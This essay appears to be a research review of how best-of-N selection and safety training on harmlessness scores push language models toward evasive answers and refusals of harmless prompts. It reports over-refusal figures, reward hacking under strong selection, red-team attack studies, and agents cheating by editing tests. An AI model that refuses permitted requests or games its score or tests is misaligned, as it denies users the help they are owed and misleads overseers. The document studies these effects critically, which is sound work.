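If the comparisons cause the problem, developers can collect different ones. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues said the problem came from their own earlier data, because workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. They made two changes that are easy to confuse.

One change applied only to the evaluation. Bai and colleagues told the people comparing the finished models to choose the more thoughtful and transparent reply over the more evasive one if both were similarly harmless. The other change applied to training, where a language model replaced the workers who had judged harmlessness. For each comparison, the model received a conversation, two replies and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and gave a probability that each reply was the better one. Under one principle, the model had to identify the less harmful reply and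 choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on the resulting 182,831 comparisons and on human judgements of helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues also changed the replies being compared. Before any reinforcement learning, they had a helpful model answer harmful prompts, then criticise and rewrite each answer four times. They trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In one example, the first answer gave tips for stealing from a grocery store, while the rewritten one advised against theft and mentioned food banks. The rewritten answers were rarely evasive. Since the new model produced the pairs for comparison, those pairs probably contained few canned refusals that the new labels could favour.

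Bai and colleagues describe the resulting assistant as "virtually never evasive", but they support this with sample replies rather than a measured rate. Human raters also judged it more harmless than an assistant trained on the old human comparisons. The labels, the replies and the starting model all changed together, so these improvements can't be attributed to the new labels alone.

Under the raters' new instruction to penalise evasive answers, the harmlessness ratings of the assistant trained on the old comparisons fell late in its training. Yet a separate language model, trained to predict how harmful people would find a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4, rated the same kind of assistant as less and less harmful. Bai and colleagues suspect that the assistant was becoming more evasive. If so, training made it look better or worse depending on whether evasion lowered its score.

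New labels didn't get rid of stock phrases. When trained for too long, the new assistant became overly harsh or added the same reassurance to most of its replies to provocative prompts. One example is the line about being valued in its reply to a question about white superiority. Unlike the earlier canned refusals, these replies did engage with the question.

Bai and colleagues tried several fixes, which they judged mostly by reading the output. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated replies, and found that using many principles gave more reliable scores than using one. When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the trained assistant's replies became more extreme. They therefore limited the probabilities, and a range of 40% to 60% worked best. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 99% pushes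 two scores 4.6 points apart, while a label of 60% pushes them only 0.41 apart. With the smaller gap, a small difference in wording earns less reward, so the assistant is less likely to learn to repeat it in every reply.

Later collections of labels differ on whether an unnecessary refusal counts as a mistake. *RewardBench* includes XSTest's safe prompts, so a reward model loses marks if it scores refusals above good answers. The safety section of *RewardBench 2* has no such items. Each of its items has one refusal and three replies that comply, and the refusal is always the correct choice. Malik and colleagues checked every item by hand and left out contested categories, so the individual labels are probably sound. But a reward model that favoured every refusal would score very well on this section.

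Tanwar and Atanasova's results support this. On this safety section, their models trained only on harmlessness data scored 69.7%, while those trained on both kinds of data scored 33.4%, although the latter were far better at identifying questions that deserved an answer. The best published reward models in Malik and colleagues' comparison score about 97%. They clearly learned to score refusals highly when refusing is right, but a reward model that also scored a refusal above a careful answer about household cleaners could reach the same figure.

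## How stronger selection raises the share of evasive answers

The argument that stronger selection produces more evasive answers has three premises: some of the candidate replies to a prompt are evasive, these get the highest or nearly the highest harmlessness scores, and the system selects a reply for the user by this score alone. If all three hold, each extra candidate is another chance for an evasive reply to be generated and selected.

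### The question about cleaners at rising N

In the example about household cleaners, 30% of the model's replies are harmful, 65% are careful and relevant, and 5% are evasive. Suppose evasive replies always score highest and harmful ones lowest. The selected reply is evasive whenever at least one of the N candidates is evasive, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^N. It is harmful only if all N candidates are harmful, which happens with probability 0.3^N. Otherwise it is careful and relevant, with probability 0.95^N − 0.3^N.

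| Candidates (N) | Harmful reply wins | Careful reply wins | Evasive reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 65.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 83.0% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 80.6% | 18.5% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| 64 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |

The share of careful answers is highest with three candidates, and by then selection has removed most of the harm. Going from four candidates to sixteen removes the last 0.8 points of harm but lowers the share of careful answers by almost 37 points.

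Best-of-N behaves this way because of how it treats ranks. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) prove in *BOND* that it has the same effect as ideal reinforcement learning in which the reward is essentially the logarithm of a reply's position between worst (0) and best (1), and the penalty weight β is 1/(N − 1). Because a logarithm changes fastest near zero, moving from position 0.1 to 0.2 raises the reward by 0.69, while moving from 0.9 to 1.0 raises it by only 0.11, so selection mostly avoids bad replies. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-N harder to mislead than standard reinforcement learning. But a larger N magnifies small differences near the top. Selection multiplies the odds of getting the very top reply rather than one at position 0.95 by 1.17 when N is 4 and by about 25 when N is 64.

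According to the formulas above, a second candidate raises the careful share only if harmful replies are more common than evasive ones (assuming that neither kind exceeds half). For many sensitive questions, they probably aren't. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) took prompts that several models answered harmlessly when they always picked the most likely token, then sampled new replies at a temperature of 2, well above normal settings. Judges labelled only 0.7% to 1.4% of the new replies harmful. If 1% of the replies about cleaners were harmful, 94% careful and 5% evasive, a second candidate would lower the careful share from 94% to 90%, and each further candidate would lower it again.

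A reward model can cause this even if it ranks most pairs correctly. In the original example, only 6.5% of random pairs contain one careful and one evasive reply, and these are the only pairs in which the worse reply outscores a good one. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N is as good as any method at winning comparisons if the score rarely misorders typical pairs and the developer tunes N well. They also find that if N is too large, best-of-N still tends to select bad replies with high scores.

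### How often the candidates include evasive replies

Best-of-N can only return a reply that the model has sampled, so the effect occurs only on prompts that the model sometimes evades and sometimes answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model replied to each request 20 times across four temperatures, and another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received replies with different labels. At a temperature of 1, 13% to 24% of the requests did so within five replies.

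The labels varied most on topics where people also disagree about what counts as harmful. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. For Llama 3.1, 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

Most requests got the same label every time. If all the candidates refuse, or all of them answer, selection can't change the share of refusals. But a model that evades a prompt 5% of the time would give five replies with no evasions in 77% of trials, so some prompts that look stable would produce a mixture among 64 candidates. Larsen also used harmful requests, for which a refusal may be correct. The data show that one prompt can produce both kinds of reply, but not how often a model evades a question it should answer.

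The 5% in the example is the rate for a single prompt. Averaged over many prompts, the evasive share can rise with N only up to the share of prompts that the model evades at least occasionally. If a model always evades one prompt in twenty and never evades the others, the evasive share stays at 5% whatever N is. If it evades half of its prompts 10% of the time and never evades the other half, the average also starts at 5%, but best-of-64 raises it to almost 50%, where it levels off.

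### Scores that overlap

Real harmlessness scores don't put every evasive reply above every careful one. Even the small reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained only on harmlessness preferred the answer to the refusal on about 6% of safe prompts. To allow for overlap, let f(s) be the density of scores in a single draw and F(s) the share of replies that score below s. For the winner to have score s, one candidate must have that score and the other N − 1 must score lower. Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so the winner's density is

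N × F(s)^(N−1) × f(s).

When a careful reply and an evasive one have the same score, selection favors neither. The share of evasive answers therefore depends on how common each kind is at the scores of the selected replies, and those scores rise with N.

Suppose that careful replies' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that evasive replies' scores follow the same curve shifted up by one. The density of evasive scores divided by that of careful scores is

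exp(−(s − 1)²/2) / exp(−s²/2) = exp(s − 0.5).

This ratio grows without limit, so evasive replies eventually outnumber careful ones among the selected replies, however rare they are to begin with, but this can require a very large N. In the example, careful replies are 13 times as common overall, and the two kinds become equally frequent only at a score of about 3.07. Roughly one reply in 600 scores higher than that.

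The outcome changes if the scores of evasive replies vary less, which is plausible because refusals are often worded alike. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 87 of one Qwen model's 91 refusals of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I", and similar texts presumably get similar scores. If the scores of evasive replies have a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio becomes 2 × exp(−1.5s² + 4s − 2). It peaks at about 3.9, near a score of 1.3, then falls towards zero, so nearly all replies with very high scores are careful ones.

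The table gives the evasive share among winners in each case, with harmful replies always scoring lowest.

| Candidates (N) | Evasive replies always highest | Overlapping, equal spread | Overlapping, half the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 12% | 13% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 22% | 17% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 35% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 58% | under 1% |

Overlap makes the problem much smaller at practical values of N. With equal spread, a careful reply is still selected 65% of the time at N = 64, the same rate as with a single draw. But in both overlapping cases, the evasive share at N = 16 is more than three times its starting value.

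### What happens at very large N

As N grows, the share of evasive answers approaches their share among the highest-scoring replies, however rare those replies are. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a model with only five possible outputs. The highest-scoring output has a true quality of 0.1 out of 1, and the model produces it 0.5% of the time. Average quality first rises from 0.31 with one candidate to 0.68 with eight, because selection also favours a good output that scores fairly well. The average then falls towards 0.1, and selection picks the highest-scoring output half the time once N reaches about 140.

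Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) produced a similar curve with real text in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and altered the score so that it was accurate except near the top, where higher scores went with lower quality. As N increased, quality rose and then fell.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as N grows, true quality under best-of-N either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. This is too general. In the half-spread case, the careful share reverses twice, rising to about 86% at four candidates, dipping to about 83% at around a dozen, and then climbing towards 100%. The theorem holds if the average quality of answers at a given score reverses at most once as the score increases. Without that condition, a developer who sees quality falling can't conclude that it will keep falling.

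The effect of stronger selection also depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a score as the sum of true quality and an error. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the replies with the highest scores are no better than average. If extreme errors are rare enough and independent of quality, quality keeps rising with the score, provided quality has no upper limit.

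The scores that one reward model gave to 16,000 sampled texts roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests that extreme errors are rare. That is only partly reassuring, because a harmlessness score's errors are related to the quality of the answer. In the equal-spread case, every score follows a bell curve, but evasive replies still come to dominate because their scores are one standard deviation too high.

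### When the score also measures the task

Developers can score answers on more than safety, which weakens the premise that answers are selected for harmlessness alone. An experiment with simulated robots suggests that safe but useless behaviour can be selected even then. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a robot choose among N short sequences of movements. A program predicted the result of each sequence and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task.

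Khattar and colleagues then added random errors to the program's predictions of where objects would be. When the task was to hand over a soda, the robot completed 50% of its attempts with five candidates but only 10% with 75. It broke no safety rule in either case.

A robot that safely fails to hand over a drink is only loosely comparable to an assistant that avoids answering, because the program made random errors and had no built-in preference for inaction. The result also comes from ten attempts per setting on a task that Khattar and colleagues chose because the effect was strong. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised safe completion slightly, from 43.8% to 47.0%.

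The average quality of replies can improve even as the number of failures grows. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), the average quality of replies to 1,000 prompts from a collection of film reviews rose with the number of candidates each reply was chosen from. But the number of unacceptable replies that were scored as good also rose, from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32.

Stronger selection doesn't always amplify a flaw. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) used best-of-N to choose AI agents' actions, with a model rating each candidate by how much it advanced the task. In 2,300 successful attempts, some with best-of-N and some without, a judge found only 17 cases of cheating, such as editing the tests that the agent had to pass. Best-of-N didn't significantly increase the rate in any setting. This result fits the argument if cheating is rare among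 the candidates and the score doesn't strongly favour it.

### Answers that become gradually vaguer

Evasion can also be a matter of degree, as when answers lose detail without turning into refusals. Suppose relevance and the harmlessness score both follow bell curves and a straight line describes the relation between them. Best-of-N then shifts average relevance by

correlation × expected highest score among N draws,

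with everything in standard deviations. The expected highest score is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.34 for sixty-four. If the correlation among replies to one prompt is −0.3, relevance falls by 0.31, 0.53 and 0.70 standard deviations. Most of the loss comes early, since each fourfold increase in N adds less than the one before.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that selection on real text behaves much like picking the best of several draws from a bell curve. They trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger reward model, whose scores stood in for true quality. The gain in true quality followed the same square-root law that Bai and colleagues saw in scores, but only up to a limit set by the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that limit, selection mostly favours answers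 that the small model overrates. More comparisons raise the limit in this setup because the errors come from too little data. But if judges systematically prefer refusals, collecting more of the same judgements would make the score favour refusals more reliably.

The linear rule can't explain why quality rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues apply it to a score that equals true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, and find that quality should rise more slowly than the score but never fall. In their experiments, quality eventually fell, which they attribute mainly to the score becoming less accurate for replies unlike those in its training data.

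The rule also fails badly when every reply is either fully relevant or fully evasive. Suppose the scores in the cleaners example follow a bell curve, with evasive replies making up the top 5%. The correlation between score and relevance is then −0.47, so the rule predicts that 84%, 77% and 71% of winners will be relevant at N = 4, 16 and 64. The true figures are 81%, 44% and 4%. A developer who measured the correlation on ordinary samples would predict relevance well for 4 candidates but greatly overestimate it for 64.

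### Does best-of-N leave other qualities alone?

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove that best-of-N's win rate is less than one percentage point below the highest that any method could achieve at the same distance from the original model. They conclude that best-of-N improves the quality a developer selects for while "minimally affecting off-target aspects" of the text, which seems to contradict the argument that stronger selection produces more evasive answers.

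Selection has little effect on qualities that have little connection with the score. If British and American spelling are equally common at every score, selection leaves the mix of spellings unchanged. But if evasive replies tend to score higher, selecting for high scores also makes them more common. Their share can rise a lot even over a short distance. Raising it from 5% to 56% requires a distance of only about 1 nat, well within the limit of 1.84 nats for sixteen candidates.

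Gui and colleagues measured side effects only by distance and average reply length, neither of which shows whether a reply answers the question. In one of their examples, a user asks for a list of dirty words. The original model replies "how about this?", while a model trained to imitate best-of-8 replies "I'm afraid that's not something I support." They present this as a case in which side qualities stayed the same, but although both replies are short, the new one is a flat refusal.

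### Why training can go further than selection

Best-of-N can multiply a reply's probability by at most N, because a reply can't be selected unless the model samples it. If the model gives a canned line once in 1,000 replies, users will see it at most 1.6% of the time with best-of-16. Training has no such limit, because each round starts from the model that the previous round produced.

Sessa and colleagues use the fact that applying best-of-N to the winners of best-of-N is the same as applying best-of-N² to the original model. Three rounds of training a model to imitate best-of-4 would therefore match best-of-64 if the imitation were perfect. In the original cleaners example, the evasive share would rise from 5% to 18.5%, then 56.0%, then 96.2%, even though the final model draws only one reply per question. If the one-in-a-thousand line always scored highest, three rounds of best-of-16 would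 raise its share to 98%. Real training imitates imperfectly, and the line may never be sampled during training.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of replies, while reinforcement learning also responds to the differences between their scores. Suppose evasive replies score 0.41 points higher than careful ones, the gap that results if judges prefer them 60% of the time. The original model gives 13 careful replies for each evasive one. At the theoretical optimum, the trained model gives about nine careful replies for each evasive one with β = 1, but more than four evasive replies for each careful one with β = 0.1.

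Training a model on one prompt can change its replies to others. Best-of-N doesn't change the model, and it returns an answer to the question about cleaners if none of the candidates is evasive. But a model rewarded in training for refusing requests about bombs may begin to refuse questions about cleaners too. Wahi similarly argues that changing a model's parameters can make very unlikely behaviour common and carry it over to new inputs.

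Training can also weaken useful correlations that selection preserves. Suppose harmlessness and responsiveness have a correlation of 0.5 because careless replies tend to be both harmful and unresponsive. Under the linear rule, best-of-16 selection raises harmlessness by 1.77 standard deviations and responsiveness by 0.88. Training could raise harmlessness by the same amount by, for example, replacing details with stock reassurance, and responsiveness might then stay the same or fall.

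*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under strong assumptions, that best-of-N and ideal reinforcement learning become equivalent if both stay within the same distance of the original model. In practice, reinforcement learning moves further from the original model for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal reward model scores rather than equal distances, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak in true quality. They used a single measure of overall quality and didn't count evasive answers, so we can't tell from their comparison which method produces more of them at a given harmlessness score.

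## What experiments found as selection for harmlessness grew

No published experiment seems to have tested the argument directly by sampling one model at several values of N, selecting by a harmlessness score alone and counting the evasive answers among those selected. Researchers have varied N for general reward models, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that performance commonly rises and then falls as N grows. The available experiments on harmlessness compare a model with and without selection, or train models for longer or on more safety data.

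### Attacks on a model with and without selection

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers in the United States try to make Anthropic's assistants misbehave. The workers made 38,961 attempts on four kinds of assistant, each in three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The first was a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt. The second had 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third, called rejection sampling, generated 16 replies with the second and kept the two that scored highest for harmlessness. Ganguli and colleagues trained the fourth with reinforcement learning on the same score.

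Workers rated the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4. By these ratings, the 14 examples made no clear difference, while rejection sampling made the assistant the hardest to attack at every model size. The rejection-sampling assistant drew its replies from the assistant with 14 examples, so the difference between the two comes from selection alone. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that selection may have worked so well because the chosen replies "tend to be harmless by being evasive".

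That remark is an impression from reading the conversations. Ganguli and colleagues didn't count evasive replies or try any N other than 16, so the experiment can't show whether evasion increases steadily with N. They also tested only hostile conversations, in which withholding an answer was often right, and didn't measure how often the rejection-sampling assistant avoided innocent questions.

Two features of the design probably made evasion less common than it would be under pure best-of-16. First, every assistant offered two replies at each turn, and the worker continued with the more harmful one, which would often have been the runner-up. In the cleaners example, if evasive replies always score highest, the winner among 16 candidates is evasive 56% of the time, but the runner-up only 19%. Second, the score selected less strongly for harmlessness because Ganguli and colleagues had also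 trained it on comparisons of helpfulness. They did this because they knew that a model could be harmless simply by refusing to help, but they still noticed evasive replies.

The harmlessness scores in this study are weaker evidence than the workers' ratings. At 52 billion parameters, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning reached the same average score, but rejection sampling had used that score to choose replies and reinforcement learning had used it to train the model. The ratings are more independent, though noisy. When other people reviewed a sample of conversations with two of the assistants, agreement on how far the attack had succeeded was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

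### Reinforcement learning beyond the comparison data

Many of the early assistants that Bai and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning gave the same exaggerated replies, such as recommending therapy, to any question that was even slightly sensitive. This made them much less useful.

To find the cause, Bai and colleagues tracked the scores of a 52-billion-parameter model during training, separately for prompts from the attack conversations and prompts from people who wanted ordinary help. On the attack prompts, the average score climbed into the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had seen few human judgements of similar replies. On the requests for help, scores stayed well within the range of the data. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

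One reward model, trained on helpfulness and harmlessness, produced both sets of scores. Including helpfulness in the score therefore didn't prevent the imbalance, presumably because a short refusal to a hostile prompt could still score very well. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training. They report that changing this share could produce models that avoided nearly every sensitive topic or models that almost always engaged.

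This is the closest Bai and colleagues come to showing that evasion depends on how strongly a model is trained for harmlessness, but they describe it as their experience and give no rates. Their final model still avoided some harmless questions. Asked who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it had no criteria for deciding and no opinions on such matters. Yet it fully answered a more sensitive question, whether people with mental illness are crazy. Bai and colleagues chose the questions, but for each one they showed the reply with the median score among 17 samples, so they could not pick the best or worst reply.

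### More safety data in Llama 2

In 2023, while developing its Llama 2 chat models, Meta trained six models with different amounts of safety data. Each used the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Meta then scored the models' replies with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness.

With more safety data, the average safety score improved greatly and the most unsafe replies gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. Meta attributes the steady helpfulness score to the models already having enough helpfulness data. But its researchers noticed more cautious answers to certain questions, so they trained a classifier to detect over-refusal, which they call false refusal.

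| Test prompts | Lowest false-refusal rate | Highest false-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests for help | 0.006% (1 reply) | 0.05% (8 replies) |
| 210 harmless prompts that sound dangerous | 15% | 27% |

The refusal rate rose with the share of safety data for both ordinary requests and borderline prompts. For ordinary requests it remained negligible, so it could hardly have affected the average helpfulness score. On the 210 borderline prompts, the increase amounted to about 25 more refusals. One model refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, on the grounds that it was an illegal drug.

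The 15% at the low end suggests that the models also learned to refuse from something other than the added safety data. Even so, this is the clearest of the early results, because it counts an evasive behaviour at several levels of safety training and shows that helpfulness fell almost entirely on questions that resembled dangerous ones. A developer who looked only at average helpfulness would have concluded that the extra safety training did not make the models less helpful.

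### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for refusing

More recent experiments often try to prevent over-refusal during training. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for 300 steps of reinforcement learning, with another model as the judge. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the judge's probability that the reply would help cause harm. On borderline and ordinary prompts, which made up 60% of the total, the reward was one minus the probability that the reply declined or deflected the request.

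They trained each model twice with different random seeds. The table compares the trained models with their starting points. The second column gives the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench collection that led to harmful replies. The third gives refusals of 1,319 hard but harmless prompts from Cui and colleagues' OR-Bench. The last shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers over its starting point's when both were given ordinary instructions.

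| Model | Harmful replies | Refusals of harmless prompts | Win rate against starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, start | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama, first run | 4.0% | 25.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama, second run | 15.3% | 15.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen, start | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen, first run | 5.3% | 47.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen, second run | 4.7% | 76.9% | 19.7% |

After training, Qwen refused about three to four times as many harmless prompts as before, even though the training penalised such refusals, while Llama refused fewer. So the same reward can increase over-refusal in one model and reduce it in another. Chance also matters, since the two Qwen runs had almost the same rate of harmful replies but refusal rates 29 points apart. Researchers who train a model only once could easily mistake a difference this large for an effect of their method.

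In both Llama runs, the model refused less often after training than before, yet the judge preferred the original model's answers to ordinary instructions about two thirds to three quarters of the time. Training had made the answers worse in a way that can't be measured by counting refusals. They may have become vaguer, but the win rate doesn't separate vagueness from other faults. Adding a helpfulness score to the reward recovered most of this loss, but one Qwen run with that addition still refused 70% of the harmless prompts.

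### Training on examples of refusals

Other recent experiments train models to imitate written refusals, without using a score. Their results are most relevant to the variant of best-of-N in which developers train a model on its highest-scoring answers. If those answers are often canned refusals, the training data will be similar to the data in these experiments.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) varied the number and content of such examples. They started with four language models without chat training and trained each on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers, plus 256 to 2,048 harmful prompts with safe replies. One version of these replies contained only a stock refusal, another only the reason for refusing, and a third both. The table shows how many of XSTest's safe prompts Llama 3.1 8B then answered.

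| Safety examples | Stock refusal only | Refusal and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

With stock refusals, eight times as much safety data cut the share of safe prompts Llama answered by 32 percentage points. Its compliance with AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was already only 3% and fell to 1%. With reasons alone, the number of examples made almost no difference to Llama's answers. In the other three models, the additional data cut the share of safe prompts answered by 7 to 11 points with reasons alone and by 10 to 15 points with stock refusals.

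The wording of the reasons also mattered. With 256 examples, Llama answered 80% of the safe prompts when the reasons named the specific action the user had asked about, but 66% when they referred only to "such a request". Kim and Kim argue that a stock refusal teaches a model to react to alarming words because the refusal contains nothing about the actual request. Consistent with this, *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that models refused fewer harmless prompts when a larger share of the safety examples contained explicit reflection on whether the request was safe, while safety stayed the same.

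*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports the largest increase in over-refusal. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for manipulative political persuasion. After four passes through one version of the data, the model refused 85% of harmful political prompts, up from 9%, and its rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests in general fell from 26% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%, although these have little to do with politics.

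In *Safety for Whom?*, later versions of the models sometimes refused fewer harmless prompts and gave more harmful replies, so further training didn't steadily increase unnecessary refusals. The training data made a larger difference. When the researchers mixed in the model's own verified answers to harmless prompts, two related versions refused 4% and 5% of harmless prompts after four passes through the data. They gave slightly more harmful replies than versions trained on answers to harmless prompts from elsewhere.

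*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation for why evasive answers spread to unrelated questions. Training a model to give a certain reply to one prompt also makes that reply more likely for other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes them internally. In the study, models trained to refuse toxic prompts came to refuse more than 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic, and the effect appeared early in training.

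A heavier weight on refusals doesn't always have this effect. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian et al. (2026) set the weight on examples of complete refusals to 0.5, 1 and 2 in training that also included a second safety objective. Llama 3.2 3B refused 16%, 2% and 15% of XSTest's safe prompts at the three weights. The middle weight also gave the lowest average rate of successful attacks in all five models tested. Raising the weight from 1 to 2 therefore made Llama 3.2 3B both less safe and less useful, so this result doesn't show what happens when stronger training makes a model more harmless.

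### Does the effect persist in current models?

Researchers were still working on over-refusal in 2026. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models become markedly over-cautious after safety training. With one earlier method it tested, models refused many harmful requests but often refused far more of the benign ones too. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) proposes reducing the problem in models that reason before answering by rewarding them for exploring a harmful line of thought and then returning to a safe answer.

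A larger model doesn't solve the problem on its own. Kim and Kim trained models with 70 and 72 billion parameters on stock refusals, and the models answered only 38% and 53% of XSTest's safe prompts. When trained on reasons alone, they answered 75% and 79%.

Strong safety training doesn't have to make a model evasive. Under the same judge, Meta's released chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 85% of the safe prompts and complied with only 7% of AdvBench's harmful ones. It over-refused far less than any of the stock-refusal versions. The released Mistral model answered 96% of the safe prompts but complied with 69% of the harmful ones.

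These experiments show that training methods in use in 2026 can still cause the effect. The experiments are weak evidence about how often the newest assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refuse innocent requests, because most of the models tested were small and open, and many dated from 2024. Low refusal rates on XSTest wouldn't show that the newest assistants rarely refuse such requests, because its questions are too simple for the strongest models, as *FalseReject* (2025) points out.

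### Refusals and off-topic answers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns refusals. Meta used a classifier to detect them, and Lee and colleagues used a model to check for them on harmless prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) counted them by keywords and acknowledges that this may not reflect how useful the replies were in practice.

Two of the judges also cover some other kinds of evasion. During training, Lee and colleagues asked their judge whether a reply deflected or declined the request. Kim and Kim told their judge to count superficial or off-target advice as a refusal. But they also told it to count any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, even if the answer was complete, so their figures combine changes of subject, plain refusals and useful answers with a warning attached. None of these studies reports a separate rate for answers unrelated to the request.

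The evidence for strictly off-topic answers consists of examples. The best one comes from Meta, which asked its six models about the taste of "sex in a pan", a dessert. The model trained without safety data wrongly described a spicy Thai dish, but its answer was still about food. The model trained with all the safety data warned against sexual activity with a pan and offered information on sexual health. Between these two replies, the safety score rose from 0.53 to 0.92, while the helpfulness score fell from 0.18 to 0.07. Meta picked this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such replies were.

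In another method, Meta put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of hostile prompts, collected the model's replies and trained the model to give those replies without the instruction. When the original answer was already good, the new one was often less relevant. Asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy, the model originally explained that the symbol came from a nineteenth-century cartoon. With the instruction, it only lectured the user about stereotypes.

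Meta limited the damage by keeping a reply generated with the instruction only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. This selection by safety score apparently reduced the number of vague answers. Meta found that the instruction could lower the safety scores of replies that had scored well without it, so its reward model ranked a relevant answer above an evasive one at least some of the time.

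## Range restriction: why a score looks weaker among the answers it selected

A developer who suspects that a harmlessness score favours evasive answers might ask judges to rate whether the answers users received are both safe and responsive, then correlate the ratings with the scores. Each of these answers has already won a best-of-N selection, so their scores are all high and close together, which lowers the correlation even if the score is good. A low correlation would therefore not by itself show that the score is nearly useless.

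Psychologists call the effect range restriction and know it well from hiring. An employer who hires only applicants with excellent test results never sees how the others would have performed. Among the people hired, test results differ so little that other influences, such as motivation or a good manager, account for most of the differences in performance.

The restriction is direct if the developer selected the answers by the measure under study, such as a harmlessness score. It is indirect if the developer selected them by something else that is correlated with the measure, as when the measure is a relevance score computed afterwards for answers selected by harmlessness.

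### How far the correlation falls

Suppose the score and the criterion each have a standard deviation of 1 among all candidates, and their correlation is r. If their relation is linear, the criterion equals r times the score plus a remainder unrelated to the score. The first term has a variance of r², and the remainder has a variance of 1 − r².

Selection by the score narrows the score's standard deviation to a fraction u of its original size. The variance of the part that follows the score shrinks to r²u², but the remainder keeps its full variance because selection took no account of it. The new correlation is the standard deviation of the part that follows the score, divided by that of the whole:

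r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, work out an example with two measures. Selection uses only the first, which has a validity of 0.50. The second has a validity of 0.45, and the two measures correlate at 0.50.

| Share kept | Spread of the selecting measure (u) | Validity of the selecting measure | Validity of the unused measure |
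|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

In the last row, u is 0.371 before rounding. The top of the formula is 0.50 × 0.371, or 0.186. The bottom is √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.138), or 0.886, so the validity falls to 0.21. The selecting measure accounts for 25% of the variation in performance among all applicants but only about 4% among the top 5%.

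The unused measure loses less because selection narrows its spread only indirectly. Let b be its validity, a its correlation with the selecting measure, and k the share of the selecting measure's variance that selection removes, which is 1 − u². Its validity after selection is

(b − ark) / √((1 − a²k)(1 − r²k)).

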